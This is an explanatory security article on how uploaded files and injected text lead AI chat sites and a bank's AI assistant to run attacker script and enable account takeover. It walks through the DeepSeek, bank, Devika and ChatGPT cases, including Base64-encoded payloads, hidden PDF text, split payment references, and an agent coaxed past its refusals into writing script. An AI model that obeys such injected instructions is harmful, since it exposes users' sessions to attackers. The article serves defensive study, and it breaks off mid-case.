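# Cross-site scripting and prompt injection on AI web platforms: how uploaded files can take over accounts

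## What must go wrong for an uploaded file to take over an account?

AI chat sites let people attach files to a conversation. The site extracts the text, passes it to a language model with the user's question, and displays the model's reply (and often the file itself) in a web page where the user is logged in. Account takeover means gaining the ability to act as another user, for example to read their conversations or change their settings. An uploaded file can make this possible through cross-site scripting (XSS) or prompt injection. XSS is a fault that lets an attacker's script run in a page as if the site had written it. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. *DeepSeek AI*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes a 2024 case in which the two worked in sequence, and a text file was enough to run script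 in the chat page of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. DeepSeek fixed the fault about a day after hearing of it.

Files suit this kind of attack because people routinely upload documents somebody else wrote, such as a CV, an invoice or a contract from the other side's lawyer.

### How a browser keeps sites apart

A web page reaches the browser as HTML, which is text with tags in it. The browser turns that text into a tree of objects called the Document Object Model (DOM) and draws the tree on the screen. Tags and ordinary words arrive in the same stream of characters, so the browser can tell them apart only by punctuation. For example, `<b>total</b>` produces a bold word, while `<script>alert(1)</script>`, when it is in a page the browser is loading, produces a program that immediately opens a box with the number 1 in it. Security testers use this harmless box to check whether a script ran.

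Script here means JavaScript. It can read and rewrite the tree, read the browser's storage and send requests to servers. Chat sites consist largely of script. The page arrives nearly empty, and the site's own script fetches the conversation and adds it to the tree message by message.

People keep many sites open in one browser, and some may be hostile. *Same-Origin Policy*, a chapter in the textbook for Berkeley's computer security course, CS 161, gives the example of a malicious page open next to Gmail. That page should not be able to read the user's mail or send any. Browsers keep the two apart by origin, which is the scheme, host and port of a web address. Under the internet standard, *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), two addresses have the same origin when all three parts match. For example, the settings and conversation pages of an invented chat site, chat.example, share the origin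 (https, chat.example, 443). A server at files.chat.example has a different origin because its host is different. Anything on chat.example that uses plain http or port 8443 also has a different origin.

The path, which is the part of a URL after the host and port, doesn't affect the origin. Barth illustrates the problem with a university that hosts all its students' home pages in folders on one host, so the pages all share an origin. The university's application for managing grades has its own host and therefore a separate origin. A chat site that serves uploads from a folder on its main host gives those files the same origin as the chat application, as if the university had put students' pages on the grades host.

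The browser rules based on this idea are called the same-origin policy. W3C's *Same Origin Policy*, a page from the web's main standards body, warns that there is no single policy, since the rules differ between browser functions. Generally, a script from another origin cannot read the DOM of a chat.example page or the data that chat.example stores in the browser, and it cannot read the server's responses unless the server opts in. Sending requests to another origin is mostly allowed. W3C observes that if it were banned, each site could link only to itself.

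A script gets its privileges from the page that runs it, regardless of who wrote the script. Barth explains that when a page loads a library from another server, the browser runs that library with all the page's privileges.

### How a site remembers a login

Each request from a browser is independent of earlier ones, so after checking a password, the server gives the browser a session token, a secret string that the browser sends with later requests to prove it has logged in. Sites usually keep the token in a cookie or in localStorage.

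A cookie is a short string that a server sends with a response and the browser returns with later requests. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), the current draft of the cookie standard, gives the example of a session identifier called SID. Once the server sets it, the browser attaches it to requests without help from the page. If the server marks the cookie HttpOnly, the browser still sends it but hides it from scripts. Cookies also have looser boundaries than origins. The browser sends a host's cookies regardless of port, and a server can widen a cookie's scope to include every subdomain.

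localStorage is a browser storage area that is separate for each origin. The site's script saves the token there and adds it to each request. According to *Window*, a page in MDN's web developer reference, the data has no expiry time and persists between browser sessions. Any script running in the same origin can read it, and localStorage has no setting like HttpOnly to prevent this. *Secure Browser Storage*, by the login-system vendor Auth0, therefore rates localStorage as ineffective protection against XSS.

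An ordinary session token is a random string that the server looks up in a table of sessions. Some sites instead use a signed token, which contains facts such as an account number and an expiry time, along with a cryptographic signature that the server checks. Altering the contents makes the signature invalid. But a copy of the token has the same signature as the original, and by default the server accepts it from whoever presents it, which is why it is commonly called a "bearer token". The site still has to keep the token in a cookie or in localStorage, so signing does not hide it from a script.

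### Types of cross-site scripting

An attacker can normally run scripts only on sites they control, and the same-origin policy stops those scripts from reading data on other sites. CS 161's *Cross-Site Scripting (XSS)* explains that XSS gets around this restriction by making the victim's browser run the attacker's script with the origin of a legitimate site. The policy still applies, but it lets the script read that site's data because both now have the same origin.

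MDN's *Cross-site scripting (XSS)* says a website is vulnerable when it accepts input that an attacker could have crafted and puts that input in a page without making sure that it cannot run. A site that takes uploads accepts such input by design, so whether it is safe from this attack depends on how it handles the input. The point where text turns into code is called a sink, and it is typically a line in the site's own script that inserts a string into the page as HTML. If that line inserted the string as text instead, the browser would display the attacker's tags as ordinary characters. Output encoding gets the same result by rewriting special characters, so that the browser displays an angle bracket instead of opening a tag.

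OWASP's *Types of XSS*, from a non-profit that publishes much of the standard guidance on web security, describes three kinds:

- Reflected XSS occurs when a site puts part of a request straight back into its response, for instance when a search page repeats the search term.
- Stored XSS occurs when a site saves the input, say in a comment field, and later serves it to a victim.
- DOM-based XSS, which Amit Klein defined in 2005, leaves the server's response unchanged. The site's own script picks up attacker-controlled data already in the browser, such as part of the page's address, and handles it in a way that makes it run.

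The kinds of XSS overlap, so since 2012 researchers have also sorted it by whether the unsafe step happens on the server or in the client (the browser). *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) classes the DeepSeek case as reflected because the page displayed the model's reply immediately. It adds that a saved reply could become stored XSS, and that a DOM-based variant could arise if script in the browser inserted the reply unsafely. Under OWASP's stricter definition, that last variant would be client XSS but not DOM-based, because the reply came from the server. The label matters less to an attacker than who will open the content, and on a chat site that saves conversations, a single reply can be both reflected and stored XSS, because the page renders it when it arrives and again whenever somebody reopens the chat.

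### Direct and indirect prompt injection

A chat site gives its language model one long text containing the site's standing instructions, the user's question and the contents of any attached file. The model generates its reply from all of this text, so an instruction inside the file can steer the reply.

Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types the instructions into the chat, and indirect when the model reads them in a file, page or record. OWASP's *LLM01*, an earlier entry in the organisation's list of risks for language-model applications, equates direct injection with "jailbreaking", where a malicious user overrides or exposes the site's hidden instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker is someone other than the user, who may be innocent. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian included such a case in a test site for concert tickets. The attacker posts a concert review with a hidden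 instruction. When another person asks the site's assistant about that concert, the assistant retrieves the review, and the model may carry out the instruction on that person's behalf. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian credit Perez and Ribeiro with first demonstrating that a line such as "ignore the previous prompt" could override a site's instructions, and Greshake and colleagues with extending the attack to outside data.

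XSS and prompt injection both happen when data and commands travel in the same channel and a program treats some of the data as commands. In XSS, a browser runs the data as code, and in prompt injection, a model follows it as instructions. A site can prevent XSS more reliably because HTML has an exact grammar, so a developer who encodes an angle bracket knows what the browser will do with it. A prompt in English has no such grammar, and Embrace The Red wrote in 2024 that no fix for prompt injection existed.

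They also differ in what the attacker gains. Injected script runs in the user's logged-in page, while a model that follows injected instructions can produce text and take whatever actions the site allows. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web security in the age of language models, notes that prompt injection can mimic the effects of XSS by exposing user data. But leaking a conversation is not the same as taking over the account, which generally requires the model's text to reach a sink. According to Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, the model usually carries the attacker's influence to an existing web fault rather than creating a new one.

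OWASP has a separate name, "improper output handling", for a site's failure to check what the model produces. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* lists JavaScript or Markdown from a model as a source of XSS and advises developers to "treat the model as any other user", that is, to trust its output no more than a stranger's input. When OWASP revised its list in August 2026, prompt injection stayed first and improper output handling came last of the ten, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The ranking covers every sort of application, so it is a poor guide to the danger from uploaded files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that even the top entry rests on few recorded incidents.

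### One file on chat.example

Suppose chat.example has the usual features and Ana, a bookkeeper, uses it at work. A supplier sends her a price quotation as an HTML file, quote.html. Someone has broken into the supplier's mailbox and added a sentence addressed to language models and a script that opens an alert box to the file. Ana logs in, attaches the file and asks for a summary.

1. Upload. Ana's browser sends the contents of the file, its name and a media type, a label such as text/html or image/png. The page then lists the file by name. The attacker chose that name, so a page that inserts it as HTML has already given the browser something to interpret.
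2. Storage. The server saves the bytes. Nothing interprets them yet, but the site's design settles two matters that decide a lot later on, namely the address from which the server will deliver the file and the media type it will attach.
3. Text extraction. A program on the server interprets the file's format and keeps the words. A careless parser can endanger the server here (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe such a fault in XML parsers), though that is a different attack from the one on Ana's account. A good extractor drops the script. The sentence addressed to the model survives, because it is ordinary text.
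4. Model context. The site joins the extracted words to its own instructions and Ana's question. The model may now interpret the attacker's sentence as an instruction.
5. Reply. The model generates a summary, or whatever the attacker asked for instead. The server sends it to Ana's browser and saves it in her history. At this stage it is still only a string of characters.
6. Markdown rendering. Models format their replies in Markdown, a light notation in which asterisks mark bold text. Script in the page converts the Markdown to HTML and inserts the result. Markdown allows raw HTML in between its own marks, so a converter that lets it through delivers the model's tags to a sink, and the browser interprets them. Browsers do not run a plain script tag that arrives by the usual insertion method, but HTML has other places to put script, among them the address of an embedded frame.
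7. File preview. Ana wants to check a figure and clicks on quote.html. Her browser fetches the original and interprets it according to the media type and the design of the viewer.

After text extraction, the site has two versions of the file. The model receives the text without its tags, while storage keeps the original file with the script intact, so cleaning one version does not make the other safe.

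### Three routes to running script

An attack through the model's reply works only if the model obeys the file and produces active HTML, and the page then renders it. The uploaded file need not contain any tags, because the model can decode or assemble them from innocent-looking text, so a scan of the upload for script would find nothing. But the attack is less dependable than an ordinary web attack. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested a related attack, which used a model to make a server send forbidden requests, on seven models and found that susceptibility varied substantially.

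An attack through the site's file viewer takes fewer steps and doesn't involve the model, so making the model more resistant to prompt injection wouldn't prevent it. Barth explains that browsers decide how much authority to give a file by its media type; an image gets none, while an HTML document gets the full authority of its origin. If chat.example delivers quote.html from its main host as text/html and Ana's browser opens it as a page, the alert-box script runs as chat.example's own code. If the site delivered the same file as plain text, the browser would only show its source. When Barth wrote, however, some browsers guessed the type from the file's contents, and a wrong guess could give an image file the privileges of a document. Many viewers also convert spreadsheets or word-processor files to HTML and insert that in the application's page, so the converter's output has to be safe whatever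 the original file's media type.

Some sites run untrusted script on purpose. A user asks for a chart or a small game, the model writes a page containing script, and the site shows it beside the chat in a sandboxed frame, an embedded page whose powers the browser restricts. In the strict configuration, the frame gets an origin that matches no other, including the site's. The attacker's script already runs in the frame, but it has to escape to take over the account. It can do so if a wrong setting gives the frame the platform's own origin. It can also use postMessage, a browser function for passing messages between origins, which Barth lists among the deliberate exceptions to isolation. The message is only data, but if the surrounding page inserts it as HTML, that insertion is the sink the attack needs.

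### Five conditions for a takeover

For any of these routes to end in a takeover, five conditions have to hold at once:

1. The victim opens content that the attacker wrote.
2. The content reaches a sink.
3. The script runs in the platform's origin.
4. The script can read or use the session.
5. The script can send data out, or act on the spot.

If Ana opens only content that she wrote herself, she can attack only her own account. A fault that users can trigger only against their own accounts is called self-XSS, and testers often find it by asking a chatbot to print active HTML. Embrace The Red calls attacking one's own account "less interesting" for this reason. An attack on someone else becomes possible when uploaded documents, shared chats or shared files bring another person's text into the victim's session.

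If Ana opens the supplier's file on a site with no working sink, the alert box never appears, because the page encodes the reply and the viewer shows source code as text. Sanitisation can also stop the script by removing the active parts of HTML while keeping the formatting. A Content Security Policy (CSP), a list of rules about which scripts and connections a page may use, can block script that slips through. The model may still follow the attacker's instructions and give Ana a false summary, but the attacker does not take over her account.

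Suppose instead that the viewer does run the script, but from a separate domain that the company uses only for files. The alert box opens, but the script's origin is the file domain, so the same-origin policy keeps it from accessing chat.example's pages and localStorage. A subdomain such as files.chat.example gives less protection than a separate domain. If chat.example sets its session cookie to cover all its subdomains, the browser also sends the cookie to files.chat.example, and a script there can read it unless the server marked the cookie HttpOnly.

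Once a script runs in the platform's origin, it is hard to stop it from using Ana's session. If she has logged out and the browser holds no valid token, the script gains nothing. While she is logged in, an HttpOnly cookie prevents the script from reading the token, but the browser still attaches the cookie to requests the script sends to chat.example, and the server treats them as ordinary requests from Ana. To prevent a takeover at this point, the platform must also stop the script from using the session, for example by asking for the password again before any sensitive change. Barth explains that giving pages in the same origin different privileges tends to fail because browsers do not isolate the origin's resources from one another, so a page without a privilege can usually obtain it through a page that has it.

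The last condition is that the attacker can make use of the access. A stolen token is useless to the attacker until it leaves Ana's browser, but the same-origin policy does not stop a script from sending data to another site. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cross Site Scripting*, a set of teaching notes, describes the classic method, in which a script requests an image from the attacker's server and puts the stolen data in the image's address. Strict rules on outgoing connections can block such requests. However, the application still needs its connection to chat.example, and the script can use that connection to delete Ana's conversations or change her settings without sending any data to the attacker. To stop the attack at this stage, the site would have to refuse those actions as well.

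## How can text in a document make the model write the attack?

The DeepSeek attack started from a request with no code in it. Johann Rehberger, who writes Embrace The Red, likes to test a chat site by asking its model to print the XSS cheat sheet as a bare bulleted list. The cheat sheet is a public collection of strings that run script in a browser. Rehberger tried this on DeepSeek in late 2024, soon after the company released its R1-Lite reasoning model. The model wrote the list, the chat page treated it as HTML, and the browser ran script from it.

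One string that worked was an embedded frame. A frame's address is normally that of a web page, but browsers also accept a script as the address and run it with the origin of the surrounding page. So any script an attacker could get the model to write could run as DeepSeek's own code on chat.deepseek.com.

### A text file on DeepSeek

This was still self-XSS, so the attack needed a way to pass other people's text to the model, which DeepSeek's document upload provided.

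Rehberger also had to find out what a script could steal, and used the browser's developer tools to see which cookies and stored data the site relied on to recognise a login. A token named userToken in localStorage was enough alone to take over a session.

Rehberger then prepared a file, einstein.txt, containing a string in Base64, a standard way of writing any data with only letters, digits and a few symbols. He put an instruction above the string to decode it and write only the result, and a last line below it forbidding small talk and code blocks. That last line probably mattered a good deal, because models tend to put HTML in a code block, and Markdown displays the contents of a code block as literal text. A reply with a code block would have shown the user harmless source code.

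The attack then ran as follows:

1. The user uploads einstein.txt, and the site passes the text to the model.
2. The model decodes the string and writes the result, a frame tag, as its whole reply.
3. The page inserts the reply as HTML, and the browser builds the frame.
4. The script in the frame's address reads userToken and the page's cookies and displays them in an alert box.

The demonstration stopped at the alert box. Rehberger left out the step that would send the token to an attacker's server and called it an easy addition.

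According to Embrace The Red, the encoding was meant to avoid both firewalls and refusals. Many sites have a web application firewall, which checks incoming requests for known attack strings and tends to flag a plain payload. Many models and applications also refuse requests that contain an obvious payload. A jailbreak could also have avoided a refusal, but it takes many more words. Rehberger did not report trying the file without the encoding, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek had any filter to evade. Its model had just printed a list of payloads on request, which suggests that refusals were not much of an obstacle.

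Rehberger could not find a DeepSeek channel for reporting security faults, so he reported this one through the app's "Contact Us" form. DeepSeek fixed it a day later, after a few messages.

### An invoice and two one-cent transfers

*Banking AI XSS*, published by the security firm Positive Security on 10 August 2026, describes a similar fault at the firm's own business bank, which it doesn't name. The bank's AI assistant could look up transactions and carry out tasks such as saving a new payee. A tester asked it to add a payee called "foobar", and then one called `<img src=x>`, the HTML tag for an image that doesn't exist. The reply contained a broken-image icon, so the page was rendering the payee's name as HTML.

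The next question was whether the page would also run script. An HTML tag can carry an event handler, a piece of script that the browser runs when something happens to the element, for instance when an image fails to load. The tester tried several, and later tried different wordings for the instructions to the model. The bank's defences reacted unevenly:

| What the tester sent | What happened |
|---|---|
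| An image tag with an invented event handler | The page kept the handler in the tag |
| An image tag with the usual error handler, set to open an alert box | Something blocked the request |
| An image tag with a rarer handler that needs no click | The box opened |
| Longer payloads that load script from elsewhere | The reply more often arrived encoded, and so harmless |
| The same, with a plain image tag in front | The page was more likely to render all of it |
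| Hidden text in a PDF ordering the agent to print a full name | Safeguards reacted more readily |
| Hidden text in a PDF asking to verify a strange name | The reply included the name, and the script ran |

A sanitisation library keeps only the attributes on its list, so it would have removed the invented handler. The handler survived, which suggested that no such library was in use. Whatever blocked the error handler seems to have matched a known attack string, because another handler from a public list got through at once. The first box opened within two minutes of the tester's first use of the assistant.

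With longer payloads, whether an angle bracket was encoded depended on the text before it. Positive Security guessed that one unencoded tag made the next bracket more likely to come out unencoded too. Ordinary output-encoding code treats every angle bracket the same way. If the guess is right, the model itself was generating either the bracket or its encoded form, and the page did not encode the output.

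The finished payload loaded a script from the firm's server into the bank's page. The script sent requests to the bank as the logged-in customer, fetched the customer's email address, and sent it to an outside server. The bank had no CSP, so the browser didn't block the script from loading or from sending the data out. Positive Security judged that only the second login factor still prevented an attacker from emptying the account.

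The attack so far required a customer to type the payload. The testers first got around this with a PDF invoice that contained extra text in white on a white background. A person looking at the invoice can't see this text, but text extraction ignores colour, so the model received it too. When a customer uploaded the PDF and asked the assistant to add the payee from it, the assistant took the payee's name from the hidden text, and the name contained the script.

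The attack also required the assistant to print that name, because the fault was in how the page displayed replies. The hidden text therefore contained a request to use the full "strange" name and to verify it because it was so strange. This reads like a request an awkward supplier might make, and it was less likely to trigger the bank's safeguards than an order addressed to the "Banking AI Agent".

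The other route used payment references instead of a file. A euro transfer under SEPA, the European payments scheme, can carry a reference of up to 140 characters from a restricted set that excludes angle brackets. Those limits would normally keep HTML out, and Positive Security considered XSS through a payment reference highly unlikely in a classic banking interface. But a model can decode a notation that the sender made up, so the testers wrote the names of the forbidden characters in parentheses. For example, the bold word `<b>total</b>` becomes `(lt)b(gt)total(lt)/b(gt)`. The payload was too long for one reference, so they split it across two transfers of one cent each. In the first reference, they told the model to join the parts and decode the characters in parentheses.

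When a customer then asks the assistant to list the month's transactions, both references enter the model's context. The model reassembles the payload and writes it into the reply. The customer has not accepted or opened anything from the sender.

The evidence for this version is weaker than for the invoice. The testers used their company's real account on a live banking system and did not want to send many odd payments. In their video, the customer's question repeats some of the decoding instructions. The video shows that the model could assemble the payload and that the page would run it, but it leaves some doubt about how reliably a plain question would trigger the attack. The firm also drafted payloads of 139 and 110 characters, short enough for a single transfer, but did not report sending them.

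Instructions in a payment reference can do harm even if the page never runs a script. Blue41 describes how injected text could make a European bank's financial assistant write a phishing message. The message would appear inside the bank's application and could mention real transactions, so a customer would have good reason to trust it. The customer would still have to act on the message, whereas the script in the other bank's page could use the session immediately.

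Positive Security reported the XSS fault to its bank on 13 July 2026 and heard nothing until it wrote again two days later. The bank at first thought the fault could affect only the user's own account. It acknowledged the report at 14:06 on 15 July and announced a fix at 16:34. In a quick retest that afternoon, the assistant's replies now always seemed to arrive encoded.

### Why input checks miss the payload

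Suppose chat.example scans every upload for HTML tags. The filter would catch `<b>total</b>`, but it would miss the same text in Base64, `PGI+dG90YWw8L2I+`, because the encoded string contains no tag. The tag appears later, when something decodes the string.

This mistake is much older than language models. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses that dates from 2006, covers programs that check input before converting it to its standard form. In one of MITRE's examples, a product checked a web address for angle brackets before decoding it, so an attacker could write the brackets as percent codes and pass the check. MITRE recommends decoding input before checking it and making sure that nothing decodes it again afterwards.

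That remedy works when the programmer knows which decoder comes next, but nobody can list all the ways a model might decode text. A site could decode Base64 before checking an upload, but the bank's attackers used a notation that existed only in their own two payments and explained it in an English sentence. An attacker could also describe the characters in French or ask for the first letter of each line. An input check can make an attack harder, as the bank's filter briefly did, but it can't establish that the reply will be safe, because the model hasn't written it yet.

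Devika, an open-source coding agent that people run on their own computers and use through a browser, is a simple example of the gap. *CVE-2024-5711* (2024), an entry in the OSV database of faults in open-source software, records a stored XSS fault in Devika's chat, which failed to sanitise what users typed. On 8 June 2024 the project added DOMPurify, a well-regarded sanitisation library, to the component that handles the message box.

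Tenable's *DevikaAI Stored Cross-Site Scripting* (2024) describes a gap that change left. A user types a Base64 string and asks the model to decode it. DOMPurify checks the message and correctly finds no HTML. The model then decodes the string, and Devika displays the answer without passing it through DOMPurify, so the browser runs the decoded code. Tenable added that success depends on the model and the prompt. Because the user types the string in this example, it demonstrates the gap in the filter more than an attack on another person.

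Tenable, a security company, tried to reach Devika's maintainers three times between 17 June and 23 July 2024, and published its advisory on 14 August. The copy of the advisory on Tenable's German site lists no fix.

ChuanhuChatGPT, an open-source chat interface, had the same gap. Its version of 21 January 2024 validated user input but did not sanitise the model's output, which allowed stored XSS, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-3402 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database.

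A model can write the attack by copying a script from a document, without decoding anything. *The Hidden Risk of Corporate AI Models* (Hensitskyi, 2026) describes a security test of a document editor with a built-in AI agent. The tester typed a script into a document, and the editor correctly stored and displayed it as plain text. The tester then told the agent to fetch the text and write it back as code, without encoding it or putting it in code tags. The agent refused direct requests at first but complied after a series of bland, helpful-sounding messages. Its output appeared as live HTML in a panel of proposed changes, where the browser ran it. The agent also removed some attributes that had kept an earlier attempt from working. The script eventually sent a session identifier to an outside server.

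In that test, the editor's protection worked until the agent undid it. The tester gave the instructions directly, but Hensitskyi suggests that an attacker could hide them in a document and persuade someone to load it. That single document would have to do what took the tester many messages.

In *Prompt Injection 2.0*, McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025) treat cases like DeepSeek's as a "hybrid" threat that defeats the usual protections against XSS. They are right that input validation checks what users provide and misses what the model writes. They also say that a CSP lets AI-generated content through because it counts as trusted, but a CSP has no category for text that a model wrote. Rehberger's account of the DeepSeek case does not mention a CSP.

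OWASP is also inconsistent on this point. It advises developers to encode a model's output, but it blames insufficient prompt validation in an example scenario where a crafted prompt makes a model return script to an application that does not sanitise output. Devika's maintainers had followed roughly the same diagnosis. They improved their input check, but the fault remained.

### Eight kinds of model-mediated attack

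XSS is one of several classic vulnerabilities that a model's output can trigger. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian sort them into eight classes under the label LLM2X, where X is the vulnerability's name. They draw on documented cases for five of the classes. They constructed the other three by analogy and tested one of those.

| Classic fault | What the model contributes | What then goes wrong | Basis |
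|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | A database query | The database runs it | Documented |
| Cross-site scripting | HTML with script in it | The user's browser runs it | Documented |
| Template injection | Code for a page template | The server evaluates it | Documented |
| Command injection | Settings for a tool | The tool's computer runs an extra command | Documented |
| Insecure direct object reference | The number of someone else's record | The server hands it over without checking permission | Documented |
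| Cross-site request forgery | Nothing at first | A hostile page plants a false entry in the assistant's memory | Constructed |
| XML external entities | An XML document | The parser opens a file that the document names | Constructed |
| Server-side request forgery | A web address | The server fetches it from inside its own network | Constructed and tested |

The documented cases vary in how much the model has to do. In the case that exposed other people's records, a shop's chatbot looked up any order number a visitor mentioned and gave out the customer's email and delivery address. The model only had to pick the number out of a sentence, and the order numbers followed a predictable pattern, so an attacker could count through them. In the command injection case, a file in a software project told a coding assistant to add an extra command whenever it used a certain tool for Amazon's cloud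 service, and the tool passed the whole line to the operating system.

Request forgery fits the scheme badly because the web fault comes first. In the other seven classes, attacker-controlled text passes through the model before it reaches the vulnerable component. In request forgery, a hostile page makes the victim's browser send a request that writes an entry, such as a false account number for payments, to the assistant's memory. The harm occurs later, after the model reads the entry, perhaps in a different session.

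In *TaintP2X*, He, Wang and colleagues arrived at a very similar idea from software engineering. Their program traces a model's output through an application's source code and reports when that output reaches a dangerous function. They ran it on 4,772 open-source projects and found 101 such paths in 75 of them. Of the paths, 74 led to the execution of code or commands, 15 to reading or writing files, nine to server-side requests, two to email and one to a database. When the paper came out in April 2026, developers had confirmed seven as vulnerabilities and fixed five.

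The nine paths to server-side requests suggest that this class of vulnerability, which Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian had to construct, also occurs in real software. The survey gives no figure for XSS because He and colleagues, who name it as a possible consequence, did not search for page-rendering functions. We therefore don't know how many chat sites display a model's output unsafely.

### Does the model create the fault?

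Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian claim that the model usually delivers an attack to a fault that already exists. One way to test this is to remove the model and check whether the fault remains.

*Critical Stored XSS via WebSocket CORS Bypass in Devika*, a bug report, describes a second way around the filter on Devika's message box. The server accepted live connections from any website, so a hostile page open in the user's browser could write a message straight into Devika's database. The report's test message was an image tag that opened an alert box as soon as the user looked at the project. The message never passed through a model. The component that displays the conversation inserted whatever was in the database as raw HTML, whether a model or an outside web page had put it there. The report lists no version with a fix.

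The reverse experiment leaves the model unchanged and fixes the page. The bank came close to this when it began encoding every reply. Positive Security retested the replies and found them harmless, and it reported no change to the model. The model may well still decode the payload and print it, but the customer now sees an odd string of characters.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's test of several models suggests the same. Their concert-ticket site would fetch any address the model gave it, and they left this fault in place while swapping the models. A direct request to delete a user through a forbidden address worked in all ten attempts on five of the models, but never on GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. Those two models stopped the attack by refusing, but the application was still just as faulty. The test used server-side requests in April 2026, with all ten attempts in one conversation, so it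 provides little evidence of how often current models would print a script.

MITRE had reached the same view earlier, in *CWE-1426*, its July 2024 catalogue entry for generative AI output that nobody validates. MITRE notes there that many faults filed under prompt injection look like ordinary injection, except that the dangerous input comes from a model. It compares them to second-order SQL injection, in which a program stores hostile text safely and another part of the program later puts it into a database query, treating it as safe because it came from the program's own records. MITRE discourages analysts from using the new entry for real vulnerabilities and directs them to the older ones. A page that fails to encode a model's reply belongs under CWE-116, the entry for improper output encoding, which Singh and colleagues also use.

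The word "usually" in the claim may be too strong, however. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian set out to collect cases in which model output reaches a traditional web fault, and they excluded attacks in which injected text leads an application to execute code the model has written. Their collection therefore shows that the pattern recurs across many kinds of software, but it can't show what share of all attacks through models follows it.

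The claim also fits some classes better than others. In classic SQL injection, a developer puts user input directly into a query, and the standard fix keeps that input separate from the query's structure. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian themselves point out that this fix is not enough when the model writes the structure. If an application lets a model write any query and run it on a connection that can delete tables, the code may contain no line that a reviewer would have marked as an injection flaw ten years ago. The error is the decision to give the model that much power, which would not have arisen without the model.

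For XSS, the claim holds up well if "existing" refers to the kind of fault rather than its age. The bank wrote the unsafe display code for its new assistant, but the mistake was a known one that the bank could correct within hours by an established method.

The model gave more people a way to exploit the mistake. Before the assistant was added, the payment scheme's character rules kept angle brackets out of every reference, so even a carelessly written page would have been fairly safe from attacks through that field. Once a model could read and rewrite the references, the rules no longer offered that protection. If the page renders the model's reply as HTML, an attacker can try to use any field the model reads, even one a developer considered harmless because of its format, such as a short product code or a file name without punctuation.

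## How did a clicked citation run an uploaded file in ChatGPT?

ChatGPT's citations once had a fault that allowed an attack through its file viewer, a kind of attack that doesn't depend on what the model writes. When ChatGPT answered a question about an uploaded file, it could quote the file and add a small icon that opened the original. *XSS Marks the Spot*, a post by Imperva researcher Ron Masas, describes how clicking that icon could run script in ChatGPT's own origin. Masas then found a second fault, in the links ChatGPT used to cite websites. Either fault could lead to account takeover. OpenAI had fixed both by the time Jain (2024) reported them in *OpenAI Patches Critical ChatGPT Security Holes, Averting Potential User Account Hijacks* on 20 February 2024.

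Masas had not expected to find XSS on ChatGPT's site because it used Next.js, a framework built on React, a library for drawing web pages. React inserts strings as text unless a developer deliberately overrides this. But React only controls the page it draws, and the citation icon opened the file in a separate window.

### A file with ChatGPT's origin

When a user clicked the icon, ChatGPT's script downloaded the file and put its contents in a blob, an object in the browser's memory that holds raw data. The script then opened the blob through a blob URL, a temporary address the browser creates for it. According to MDN's *blob*, the address consists of the word "blob", the origin of the page that created it, and a random identifier. On ChatGPT it would have begun `blob:https://chat.openai.com/`.

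Under W3C's draft standard for handling files in the browser, a blob URL has the same origin as the page that created it. The browser therefore treated an HTML file opened this way as a page of chat.openai.com, no matter who wrote it or where it was stored. A site that keeps uploads on a separate domain for safety loses that protection if its own script downloads a file and opens it as a blob.

Browser makers consider this normal. Someone reported in Mozilla's bug tracker that script in a blob page could read the localStorage of the site that created it, and was told that this is expected. Security researchers also knew of the danger to websites. Jun (2023) listed earlier XSS vulnerabilities involving blob URLs at WhatsApp Web, Shopify and chat.mozilla.org. It also proposed an option to give a blob URL a unique origin, so that script in it could not reach the site's data. W3C's current draft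 does not include this option.

### The fixed nonce

Masas uploaded an HTML file containing some text and a script, asked ChatGPT about it and clicked the citation. The text appeared in a new window, but ChatGPT's CSP blocked the script. The policy applied there because the browser copies a page's policies when the page creates a blob URL. Van Kesteren (2023), an editor of several web standards, called this "probably the correct design" but was uneasy about it.

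ChatGPT's policy relied on a nonce, a string that the server puts in the policy and in the tag of each script it approves. The browser runs a script whose tag has the matching string. The server has to generate a new nonce for every response so that an attacker can't guess it, as web.dev's *Mitigate cross-site scripting (XSS) with a strict Content Security Policy (CSP)* explains. But ChatGPT always sent the same nonce. Masas got the same value from another account and another IP address.

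Anyone could therefore look up the nonce on their own account and use it in a file meant for somebody else. Masas added the nonce to the script tag and uploaded the file again. This time, clicking the citation ran the script.

### Why another account got a 404

So far the attack had reached only Masas's own account. An attacker could have emailed the file to someone like Ana, the bookkeeper, but she would have had to upload it, ask a question that made ChatGPT quote it, and then click the citation. Imperva considered this hard to exploit.

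A link would be much easier to send, and ChatGPT let users share a conversation by link. Masas hoped a victim could open a shared conversation and click the citation there. But only the account that had uploaded a file could download it. When another account tried, the server returned a 404 ("not found") error, so the check that protected the uploader's privacy also blocked this attack.

### How a shared conversation got round the check

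Masas needed a file that any account could download, and found a way to share one through GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users can build and publish. A builder can attach "knowledge files" for the GPT to use. ChatGPT downloaded these through much the same interface as ordinary uploads, with an extra parameter for the GPT's ID. If the GPT was public, any account with this ID and the file's ID could download the file.

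This is a leak for someone who builds a GPT from private documents. *When GPT Spills the Tea* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) later examined the public descriptions of 651,022 GPTs, collected in July 2024. About 155,000 of them had knowledge files, and the descriptions exposed the files' IDs, which the site had no need to send. Masas's attack did not depend on that exposure, because an attacker would build the GPT and upload the harmful file, and so would already know both IDs.

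The shared conversation also had to request this file instead of the original upload. ChatGPT took the file's ID from a citation record attached to the assistant's message. Users were not supposed to write that record, but Masas noticed that its structure resembled that of the request a browser sends when a user starts a conversation. That request labels each message with a role, normally "user". Masas changed the role to "assistant" and then added a citation record to the message. The server accepted both changes.

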